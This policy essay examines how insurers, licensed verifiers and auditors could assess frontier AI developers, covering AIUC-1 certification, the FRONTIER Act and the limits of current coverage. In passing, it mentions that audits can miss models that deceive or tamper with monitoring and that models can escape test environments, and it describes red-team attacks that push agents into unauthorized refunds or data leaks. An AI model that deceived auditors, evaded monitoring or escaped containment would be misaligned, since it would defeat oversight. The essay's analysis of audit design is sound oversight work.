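Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to settle for weak assessments of AI systems too. They think these systems will be even harder to assess than corporate networks, because the risks are so varied and most insurers are unlikely to employ people who can examine the systems. Brokers and clients will probably ask for less demanding assessments again. Insurers will also struggle to decide what to require, since experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits. Weak assessments could leave insurers unable to identify and reward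 careful developers.

Schwarcz and Wolff think greater liability for AI companies would lead insurers to supply lawyers and demand symbolic safeguards. They make an exception for risks that are frequent and hard to conceal, such as self-driving car crashes. For many other risks, they would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and safeguards, and they praise California for doing this in a 2025 law on frontier AI. They argue that the United States lost two decades by leaving it to insurers to collect data on cyberattacks.

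Trout accepts much of this, including the criticism of the breach lawyers, but thinks it describes cyber insurers as they used to be. He says insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Insurers have also come to agree on some safeguards that every customer must have, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. He takes this as proof that insurers can find lasting precautions even as the technology changes.

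Scanning addresses the main weakness of a questionnaire, that the insurer has to rely on the customer's description. But Talesh and Bryan Cunningham concluded in a 2021 study, cited in Trout's earlier article, that insurers' growing use of technology and data was largely symbolic and had made little difference to their behaviour. Insurers may have improved since then. An AI insurer could copy part of the scanning method by testing a public model every day, but it would need the developer's permission to examine unreleased models or internal safeguards, which matter more for the largest risks.

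Trout shows that insurers agree on which safeguards to require but gives no figures on whether these reduced claims. He says that premiums and loss ratios have returned to their pre-pandemic levels, which suggests that claims fell too, and that would be consistent with the safeguards having worked. But he also blames the pandemic for the surge, and if he is right, claims would have fallen anyway once it ended.

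Trout also points to the profits of cyber insurance, but these are weak evidence of how well insurers assess each customer. He acknowledges that the profits come partly from exclusions and low coverage limits for the worst attacks.

Trout's argument about disclosure is more promising. He says that laws requiring companies to report breaches left them with less to hide, so insurers and their customers began to focus on preventing harm. But the effect depends on what companies have to report. American states already had breach notification laws when the lawyers in these studies were discouraging written reports, though as Schwarcz and colleagues note, those laws require only limited information. A company that has to announce a break-in, but not explain it, may have more reason to keep the explanation out of writing. A disclosure law for AI would therefore need to make companies report what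 caused an incident and which safeguards failed.

### Is insurance to blame, or the law around it?

The forensic reports are missing mostly because of the law. If companies could keep an investigation confidential without putting lawyers in charge of it, they would have less reason to avoid writing things down or to hide the results from their insurers. Schwarcz and colleagues propose allowing this, together with a duty to disclose specific evidence about the attack. The duty is essential because stronger confidentiality alone would make it harder for the victims of careless companies to win compensation.

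The law can also discourage insurers from helping customers with safety. Trout notes that courts can hold an insurer liable when it undertakes to provide serious safety services to a customer.

Clearer and stricter liability, which Trout favours, would reduce the reward for hiding evidence. If the software company's victims didn't have to prove carelessness, they would have an 80% chance of winning whatever the records showed. The lawyers would then save the insurer nothing, and the better security would be worth buying. In real cases, though, developers and their insurers would still have some reason to hide evidence, because people harmed by AI would have to prove that a particular system caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

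Insurers also deserve part of the blame for the missing reports. They set up the hotlines, chose the law firms and seldom tested whether they could lawfully see more.

Privilege has much less to do with the weak assessments *before* a policy begins. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the law stopped cyber insurers from inspecting customers properly. Insurers held back because customers could go elsewhere and because premiums based on revenue were profitable enough. Better incident data would help insurers learn which safeguards work, but customers could still choose the insurer with the shortest form. An AI developer could do the same unless insurers agreed on a minimum standard of evaluation, as cyber insurers eventually did with multi-factor authentication, or the developer had no other insurer to turn to, like the operators of American nuclear plants.

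## How do audit schemes without insurers protect independence?

Private verifiers could compete on leniency, as cyber insurers did when customers looked for the shortest questionnaire. Supporters of licensed verifiers for AI mostly accept this risk and rely on the government to control it. The government would decide what verifiers have to achieve, and a verifier that passed dangerous developers could lose its licence.

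### How licensed verifiers would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes this model in detail. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would itself have to hire one of these verifiers.

One example is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government first sets a goal, such as high confidence that even a skilled attacker couldn't get dangerous help from the model. It appoints a group of experts, who license private firms that can show their tests meet this goal. By a fixed date, every frontier developer has to sign a paid contract with a licensed firm. Developers choose the firm and can switch later. The experts keep checking the firms' methods, and a firm that does poor work can lose its licence.

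Hadfield and Clark divide the work this way because they think neither governments nor companies can do all of it well. Legislators struggle to turn their aims into technical rules quickly enough. Engineers can write such rules, but they are unelected, and many of the decisions are about values. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people today disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by a hiring algorithm.

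They also want verification to be a business. Companies invest billions in making AI more capable and far less in ways to control it. If every developer had to buy verification, investors would have a reason to fund better tests, and engineers might leave AI companies to build them. A verifier could also get licences in several countries, so a developer wouldn't have to satisfy a separate regulator in each.

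In theory, developers would choose between verifiers on cost and efficiency alone, because a verifier that missed the government's goal would lose its licence. This works best where the government can measure results. It could count the crashes of self-driving cars under each verifier and soon notice if one was too lenient. But the number of AI-assisted biological attacks may stay at zero for years whether a verifier's tests are good or bad. Experts would then have to judge the tests themselves, and if they mistakenly approved weak ones, developers could choose the most lenient verifier.

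Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and they give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had far too little money to supervise it.

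Audit schemes without insurers try to protect independence by making it easier for the government to oversee verifiers. Having several verifiers would give the government several sources of information, and each verifier would have a reason to report a rival that cheated. The government could also limit any one verifier's share of the market and make it easy for developers to switch verifiers. But this would also make it easier for a developer to leave a strict verifier.

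Hadfield and Clark add that a government might have to supervise only five or ten verifiers instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so this advantage doesn't apply there. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that an industry with two or three companies would struggle to support competing verifiers.

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for an audit

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, though he says the views are his own. A developer that opted in would have to meet a private verifier's standards and pass an audit every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models couldn't sue the developer under tort law, which lets victims claim compensation for wrongful harm.

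Ball argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. If someone uses a phone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases reached them, and that one bad ruling could set back the American industry. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money that courts award in tort cases.

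The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escaped from an internal test and harmed people. Ball also suggests that legislators could restrict the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage.

Ball's main safeguard against lenient verifiers is a shared penalty. If the government revokes a verifier's licence, all of its clients lose their protection. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier known for passing careless ones. Ball also suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

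The government might be reluctant to use the shared penalty. If three of the largest developers had the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and wants the government to reserve it for serious misconduct. It would then do less to deter verifiers from being slightly too lenient.

Weil objects to the protection itself. A developer that could be sued has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but one with this protection mainly has a reason to do whatever earns the certificate. Fewer lawsuits would also give the government one less way to find out which verifiers were lenient, since documents that come out in lawsuits might show that a verifier had missed something.

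### Can the government tell a good verifier from a bad one?

The threat of losing a licence deters a verifier from being lenient more strongly when the government is more likely to catch it and when it has more clients to lose. In an invented example, a verifier makes a profit of $300,000 a year from each of five developers, and one will leave unless it gets a pass it doesn't deserve. Refusing would lose the verifier $300,000 a year, while giving in would put the whole $1.5 million at risk. Refusing is therefore more profitable only if giving in carries more than a 20% chance of losing the licence. With only two clients, that chance would have to be above 50%.

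The threat of losing a licence is a weaker deterrent in an industry with few customers. Verifiers that also worked for other AI companies would have more to lose. Large fines could also help, because a fine can exceed everything a verifier earns from a client.

Weil thinks the chance of lenient verifiers getting caught will be too low. To catch them, the government would need a body with enough expertise to question their technical judgments and enough independence to resist pressure from powerful companies. He argues that a government with such a body would have little reason to outsource the verification.

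Hadfield and Clark concede that the government would still have to recruit technical experts, and that their model fails if politicians won't pay for supervision. Fathom puts more weight on results. In a statement on a bill in Congress, it praises the power to revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field" (Fathom, 2026). This test works well for common harms but poorly for catastrophes. The government could still learn from smaller incidents. If a model broke out of its test environment soon after a verifier approved the containment, the government would have reason to review that verifier's other work.

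Weil's objection is strong, but it takes fewer people to check an audit than to do one. A government team could read the auditor's evidence and repeat a sample of its tests without examining every model itself. Weil's proposal doesn't fully avoid the problem either, since he would keep public oversight for the extreme risks that insurance premiums don't reflect.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose an auditing system that relies less on competition and more on professional rules. Ball, Weil and a member of Fathom are among the coauthors, so people on both sides of the argument about verifiers contributed to the proposal, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

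With each step up the four levels of assurance, the developer must show the auditor more and the rules on independence get stricter.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss | Main rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the developer's interface, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest |
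| 2 | At least several months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and hidden training runs | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, income from several clients, and disclosed contract terms |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data, safety decisions and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Someone other than the developer pays |
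| 4 | Continuous | As level 3, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several teams, selected independently, probably with government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

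Both levels still let the developer pay the auditor. Only level 3, which isn't yet feasible, requires someone else to pay. Brundage and colleagues were uneasy about this and wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much larger.

Until then, they would rely on several smaller safeguards. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company they audit, and their firms would keep auditing separate from consulting. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for an auditor that accepts weaker terms. Audit firms would also avoid relying too heavily on income from one client. Other professions often limit each client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but an auditor with five equally large clients and no other work would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI might need a higher limit.

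These schemes also try to limit developers' control over what auditors see. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. The developer can correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor keeps a record of the developer's objections. Auditors can widen an investigation if they find something unexpected.

The last rule matters because a developer that chooses what gets audited can get a misleading result even from an honest auditor. A company may run dozens of versions of its models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions. An auditor who examines only the public version can misjudge the company even if the findings about that version are correct.

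Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to supervise the auditors, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would inspect audits and could take away an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but the nonprofit could hire and adapt more like a private organisation. This might ease the shortage of government expertise that worries Weil, but the new body would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the auditors and developers.

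### Bills, pilots and promises

The FRONTIER Act is the main proposal in Congress for licensed verifiers. It has sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It was still in committee in mid-September, and its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

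*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, describes two kinds of review that the bill would create. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and have an independent auditor check every year whether they followed it. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough, including for models they use only internally. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a developer is very large if it had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months.

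The second review is much more demanding, because a company can follow a weak plan perfectly. It also leaves more to the verifier's judgment, so a developer would gain more from choosing a lenient one. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would examine every year whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

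A shortage of licensed verifiers could help independence, since a verifier with a waiting list can easily replace a client it loses. Among the vehicle testing garages in Bennett and Pierce's study, those with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Legislators who want many competing verifiers may therefore have to supervise them more closely. One concern about a shortage, raised in amuse on X, is that long waiting lists at a few licensed firms would hold up new developers.

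OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer has said that outside audits aren't enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

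The states have tried different versions. Connecticut's pilot, which became law in spring 2026, will run for several years under the state's consumer protection department. Its certificates won't fully protect a developer in court, so the developer still has some reason to worry about harm that the verifier missed. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model. Saxena reports that Illinois, like California and New York, has a frontier safety law that the federal package would bring under national rules.

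California's SB 813 was closer to Ball's proposal. It offered developers protection from tort claims if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed that session, but a press report in September described it as signed, so one of the two is wrong unless legislators revived the bill in between.

Some developers have also made voluntary commitments. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it includes an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

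Evaluators embedded at a developer could see much more than an outsider who tests a model for three weeks. They might also come to share the views of the people they work beside, which is one reason auditors in other professions have waiting periods and rotation. Their independence will depend on who chooses them, who can dismiss them and who decides what they may publish. A developer that keeps all three powers could end the arrangement after one unwelcome report.

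### Other ways to keep auditors honest

*Pooled fees*, paid through a common fund like the one Tech Policy Press has proposed, should be affordable. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would cost about 0.03% of that. But developers could still choose their auditors, and if they also controlled the fund, auditors might avoid upsetting the industry as a whole.

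*Random assignment* prevents developers from choosing their own auditors. But most AI evaluators specialise, so a lottery might send an expert on deception to investigate biological risks. One solution could be to draw only the lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists, since Brundage and colleagues already expect lead auditors to use subcontractors. Developers would probably object to giving their secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen, so every firm in the lottery would need to meet the same security standard.

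*Rotation* requires an auditor to give up a client after a few years, so the auditor has less future income to protect. Gujarat already had a three-year limit before the reforms, but its pollution audits were still unreliable. Rotation is also a problem for AI audits because auditors need time to understand a developer's systems. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to stay for several years. A possible compromise is to appoint an auditor for one long term that the developer can neither renew nor cut short.

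*Back-checks* would give auditors a reason to be accurate even if developers still chose them. Having a second team repeat one level 1 audit in five, as in Gujarat, would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of each audit. The second team could discover that the first had skipped tests, used weak methods or left out a bad result, even if the two teams honestly disagreed about how dangerous the model is. It would need the same access as the first team.

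*Liability for false reports* would make a careless auditor pay damages. But an auditor that earns $1 million from an audit couldn't pay most of the damages for a $1 billion loss. The threat might also discourage good auditors from entering the business. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, while leaving careless ones liable. A court would then have to decide what good practice was in a field with few settled standards.

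With *public funding*, an evaluator doesn't depend on any developer for money. A government could also give its evaluators a legal right to examine models, which none of the other remedies does by itself. But Hadfield and Clark warn that a country leading in AI may be unwilling to hold back its own companies. Such a government could cut its evaluators' budget or ignore their reports.

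## What do insurers check when they cover AI today?

Most insurers that cover AI don't examine it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports the broker Aon's estimate that over 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are *silent*, meaning they fall under ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. A smaller group of insurers and underwriting agents sells policies specifically for AI. Some test the customer's system first, which is the closest existing practice to what Weil wants for frontier developers.

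### Three kinds of customer

Some customers are businesses that use AI. In Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), a manager at Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, says a commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as if it were an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead. Armilla sells liability insurance to businesses like this one. It also sells performance warranties to companies that make AI products, according to Wahl's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026), published on Armilla's website.

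Companies that sell AI products often need to reassure large customers to close a deal. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers liability cover to these vendors and their customers (launch announcement in Insurance Journal, 2025). Vendors can also buy ordinary technology liability insurance with an added AI clause. In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership), the consultant Joerg Proeve says that insurers price this ordinary cover on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without looking at how the AI behaves.

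Frontier developers, whose models many of these products run on, hold the usual corporate policies. Hindustan Times reports that insurers also sell them some specialist cover, with limits far below what the developers might owe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, says it covers companies that design AI models as well as companies that use them. This doesn't show that Munich Re has assessed a frontier developer, because a firm that builds a small model to detect card fraud also designs AI models.

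Vendors and frontier developers are getting harder to tell apart. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, points out that Anthropic's coding tool is itself an agent. An insurer could therefore cover a frontier developer's product after testing only that product, and learn little about the models the developer keeps for internal use.

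### From application to cover

AIUC's process is the easiest to follow because the company publishes its standard, AIUC-1. Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* uses a similar case. The company sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

The vendor first decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. AIUC then compares the vendor's practices with the standard, which had 51 active requirements in July 2026, and helps the vendor fix any gaps. For the refund agent, the vendor should allow only approved tools, cap the number and size of transactions, and keep a record of every action. The vendor may also require a person to approve sensitive refunds, but the standard lists this as supplementary. The vendor can also choose whether to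 set up a system for sending risky outputs to human reviewers and whether to let users stop the agent while it is working.

Next, AIUC attacks the agent. Its testers might try to get a refund the agent isn't authorized to give, or persuade it to reveal another customer's records. AIUC says ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks before becoming the first company to go live with insurance based on AIUC-1 (AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026)).

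An outside auditor then decides whether the vendor meets the standard. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors have to review the code, settings and logs of the live product. AIUC checks the auditor's work and issues the certificate. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited.

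The vendor pays for certification every year. Kvist agreed with his interviewer that the price starts in five figures and can reach six. The vendor also picks the auditor, as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. This arrangement worked badly in Gujarat, but here AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

Prospective customers can ask the vendor for a report that lists its safeguards and test results. AIUC leaves the final judgment to them, since a hospital and a shop may tolerate different failure rates. Zeltser warns that if the report describes the agent vaguely, it may not be the one the customer is buying. He also advises asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

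AIUC repeats its tests every three months, more often than most insurers review a customer, but the results can go out of date sooner. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a change of model, instructions or tools should prompt a new assessment of whatever the change affects. AIUC-1 requires vendors to test and approve important changes internally, so the vendor's own tests may be the only ones done on a change for up to three months.

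### Who tests for catastrophic misuse?

Two of the 51 requirements concern large-scale harm to the public, one from cyberattacks and the other from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence in the standard is the results of tests run by the *foundation model developer*, the company that trained the underlying model. If a vendor builds its agent on Anthropic's Claude, for example, the evidence on biological weapons would come from Anthropic.

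AIUC-1 largely relies on the developer's assessment for the most serious frontier risks. If that assessment is too lenient, the quarterly tests and the auditor might not catch it.

There is a practical case for this approach, since a vendor with two or three employees can't find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, and having hundreds of vendors pay for the same test would be wasteful. Kvist adds that dangers to society were the most disputed part of the standard, because a company choosing a customer-service agent may not care much whether the product could also help a hacker. AIUC included them because one bad incident could put customers off the whole industry, but it wanted to keep the checks affordable.

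This supports Weil's doubt that customers will demand enough testing for harms to other people. An insurer covering a refund agent also has very little reason to demand such testing.

### What other insurers measure

Munich Re has offered its AI cover, aiSure, since 2018. It works like a performance guarantee. As an invented example, suppose a vendor promises that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and the policy sets a minimum of 90%. If the software catches only 85%, Munich Re pays. Proeve says a policy can also pay when a model produces discriminatory results.

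This gives Munich Re a direct reason to measure performance accurately, because the measurement determines both the price and the payout. The arrangement works best when everyone can agree on the right answer, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. But Proeve points out that an AI system's rate of made-up answers depends on the questions, the evaluator and the model version. The insurer and policyholder would have to specify all of these in the contract, and the agreed test might then miss new kinds of failure.

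Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities and checks whether the customer manages risk according to international standards. Its policy covers more kinds of loss than a performance guarantee does. According to Beinsure, it covers losses from false or misleading outputs, wrong decisions by agents, leaks of private data and damage to other people's property, along with legal costs and some fines.

Testudo, a British firm, starts by looking at lawsuits over AI. These might show which industries get sued and for how much, but Proeve says there is still little data. Lawsuits against other companies are also weak evidence of whether a particular customer's system is safe, so an insurer that relied on them alone would have no use for an evaluator.

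| Seller | What it mainly measures | What triggers payment | Reported limit | Who pays the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The model's performance against an agreed minimum | Performance below the minimum, or discriminatory results | Up to $50 million | Munich Re |
| Armilla | The model's vulnerabilities and the customer's risk management | Losses or legal claims from AI errors and agents' mistakes | Up to $25 million | Insurers at Lloyd's, including Chaucer |
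| AIUC | Resistance to simulated attacks, and compliance with AIUC-1 | Liability when an agent causes harm | Up to $50 million, by its own account at launch | Other insurers, including Beazley |
| Testudo | Past lawsuits over AI | Legal claims over AI | Apparently lower than Armilla's or Munich Re's | Insurers at Lloyd's |

A Munich Re spokesman gave the company's limit in October 2026, and AIUC's limit comes from Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The entry for Testudo is the least certain because its source, AgentInsured (2026), is an anonymous market guide. The guide places Testudo with mid-sized customers and says large companies need the higher limits available from Armilla and Munich Re.

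All of these limits are small compared with the harms people fear from frontier AI. The largest is a quarter of the $200 million policy in the earlier example of two developers.

### Who loses money when the agent fails?

Munich Re pays aiSure claims with its own money, though it may pass on part of the risk. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are underwriting agents for insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. Armilla (2025) names Chaucer among the insurers behind its policy, and Proeve names Beazley as the insurer behind AIUC's.

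AIUC's founders say its pay will depend on the profit the insurers make on its policies. If a policy that would have earned AIUC $100,000 leads to a $10 million claim, AIUC loses the $100,000 and the insurers pay the $10 million, a hundred times as much. This arrangement still ties AIUC's pay to claims more closely than an ordinary sales commission would.

Kvist argues that AIUC has much more to lose than one year's pay, because after large losses insurers would stop working with it and the company would close. That is a serious threat to a young firm. Investors had put $40 million into AIUC by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*), and they could lose all of it. But insurers would leave only after claims arrive, which for rare events could take years.

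As with any liability policy, the vendor or its victims bear any losses above the limit. The frontier developer that trained the model might also be sued, but the vendor's insurer has no reason to estimate the cost of that lawsuit unless the insurer could have to pay part of it.

### AIUC's several jobs

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors meet the requirements, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. A strict test could cost AIUC a certification fee and an insurance customer. AIUC may also find it awkward to fail an agent it helped fix.

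AIUC's founders say that selling insurance gives the company a reason to certify accurately. When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, asked about the credit-rating agencies, Kvist replied that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust in its ratings. AIUC would lose money if agents it had certified caused large claims. The founders also argue that insurers need all three parts, because an insurer needs a standard to tell good risks from bad ones and an audit to confirm that a vendor meets the standard, rather than taking the vendor's word for it.

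The argument is reasonable for agents that AIUC both certifies and insures. But the other founder, Rajiv Dattani, expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing and only some to need insurance. If a vendor buys a certificate but no policy, AIUC collects a fee, has no claims to pay, and risks only its reputation, much like Moody's. A customer should therefore ask whether the certified agent is also insured, and for how much.

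Proeve objects to the combination for a different reason. He thinks test results stop being independent when the evaluator is also the insurer, and wants a separate body to measure AI risk for all insurers. He models this body on credit-rating agencies, which have had their own problems. Insurers may well find an evaluator that shares their losses more useful than one that doesn't. Vendors and their customers have more reason to want a separate body, since an insurer could use its own test results to charge more or dispute a claim.

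The outside auditors provide some protection. Schellman says it assesses clients but never advises them. But auditors need AIUC's accreditation, and AIUC reviews their work before it issues a certificate. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can give many companies the same false confidence. That warning would also apply to AIUC-1 if most vendors adopted it.

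AIUC also has close ties to the companies whose models its customers use. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann has invested in AIUC. Dattani said that Anthropic's deputy head of security was deeply involved in shaping AIUC-1. According to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by the AI security company Mindgard, AIUC's founders also come from METR, the consultancy McKinsey and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In July 2026, AIUC published a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI on AI risks hidden in ordinary insurance policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the insurance industry dismissed such warnings as a campaign to sell new products.

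These ties bring expertise that few insurers have, and there is no public sign that they have changed a test result. They matter most for catastrophic misuse, because AIUC-1 accepts developers' own results in that area. If AIUC assessed Anthropic for an insurer, it would be judging a company whose co-founder owns part of AIUC. Apollo Research, by comparison, refuses investment from organisations it evaluates.

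### Do test results change the price?

AIUC said at its launch that audit results would directly determine the cost and availability of its insurance. Fortune (2025) similarly reported that prices would reflect how safe a system was. Wahl is more cautious about Armilla, saying that lower premiums for independently assessed customers are the right long-term model and that the company is building toward it.

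No published evidence so far shows that a test result changed a premium or led an insurer to refuse cover. Proeve, who audits insurers, says he has seen no public demonstration of how to turn test results into a price. He also quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found current AI evaluations "not fit for that purpose" when it came to underwriting. Insurers do turn customers away, but the known refusals are based on what the AI is used for. Armilla, for example, avoids medical diagnosis and mental health, however well a system might do in tests.

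The ElevenLabs policy comes closest. AIUC says the test results enabled insurers to offer it. But this is AIUC's own account of a success, and nobody has described a similar company that failed the tests and was then refused coverage or charged more.

The evidence that testing changes what vendors do is slightly better. Kvist says that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of tests, and that the rate often falls by 90% once the vendor has added safeguards. AIUC hasn't had anyone else confirm these figures, and safeguards built to stop known attacks may fail against new ones. Labenz raised this problem, citing a study in which human attackers got past every defence they tried. Vendors may also have added the safeguards to get a certificate that helps them sell, in which case they would have done so without insurance.

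Dattani thinks insurers can put the failure rates from these tests straight into their pricing models. This is hard because a failure rate doesn't show how often people will attack the agent. Suppose an agent has a million conversations a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $5,000. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the insurer should expect two successful attacks a year, costing $10,000. With the same failure rate, if one conversation in 100 is an attack, it should expect 200, costing $1 million. Insurers could learn the attack rate from the agent's logs and from claims, but claims are still rare.

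Tests can also miss rare failures. A fault that appears in one of every million of an agent's conversations has a 99.5% chance of going unseen in 5,000 randomly chosen tests, yet it would appear about once a year in real use. Testers who deliberately look for weaknesses will do better than random sampling, though nobody knows by how much. An insurer can tolerate this uncertainty when the fault only leads to a refund.

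## Why has cover for frontier developers been slow to emerge?

A frontier developer could owe far more than the makers of the agents that insurers test today, and the insurance it can buy covers only a small part of what it could owe. Anthropic told investors about this problem in October 2026, in the registration statement for its planned public share offering. National Law Review quotes its warning that insuring the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". (*Capacity* is the amount of money insurers are willing to put at risk.) Anthropic added that it might not find cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". It also warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its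 insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

These warnings are weak evidence on their own because companies going public commonly disclose many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's past costs are more informative. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that its directors' and officers' insurance is getting more expensive. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Insurance policies have limits, so these promises could cost Anthropic more than its insurers would pay.

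The only reported figure for OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks is about $300 million. It comes from a 2025 Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, and OpenAI may have bought more since. Specialist AI policies provide at most $50 million each, so a developer would need at least six to reach $300 million and twenty to reach $1 billion.

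In autumn 2026, Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage Marsh Risk, told reporters that there was "too little capacity in every aspect of the risk", but that this was changing. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that these companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, but even $10 billion would be 200 times the largest limit that a specialist insurer offers.

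### Pricing a risk with little history

Insurers often use nine criteria, called the Berliner framework, to judge whether they can insure a new risk. Generative AI fails three of them outright, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers don't know how often losses will happen, how large the largest loss could be, or what their customers are doing with AI. A policy limit partly solves the second problem, which helps explain why insurers offer developers small policies instead of none.

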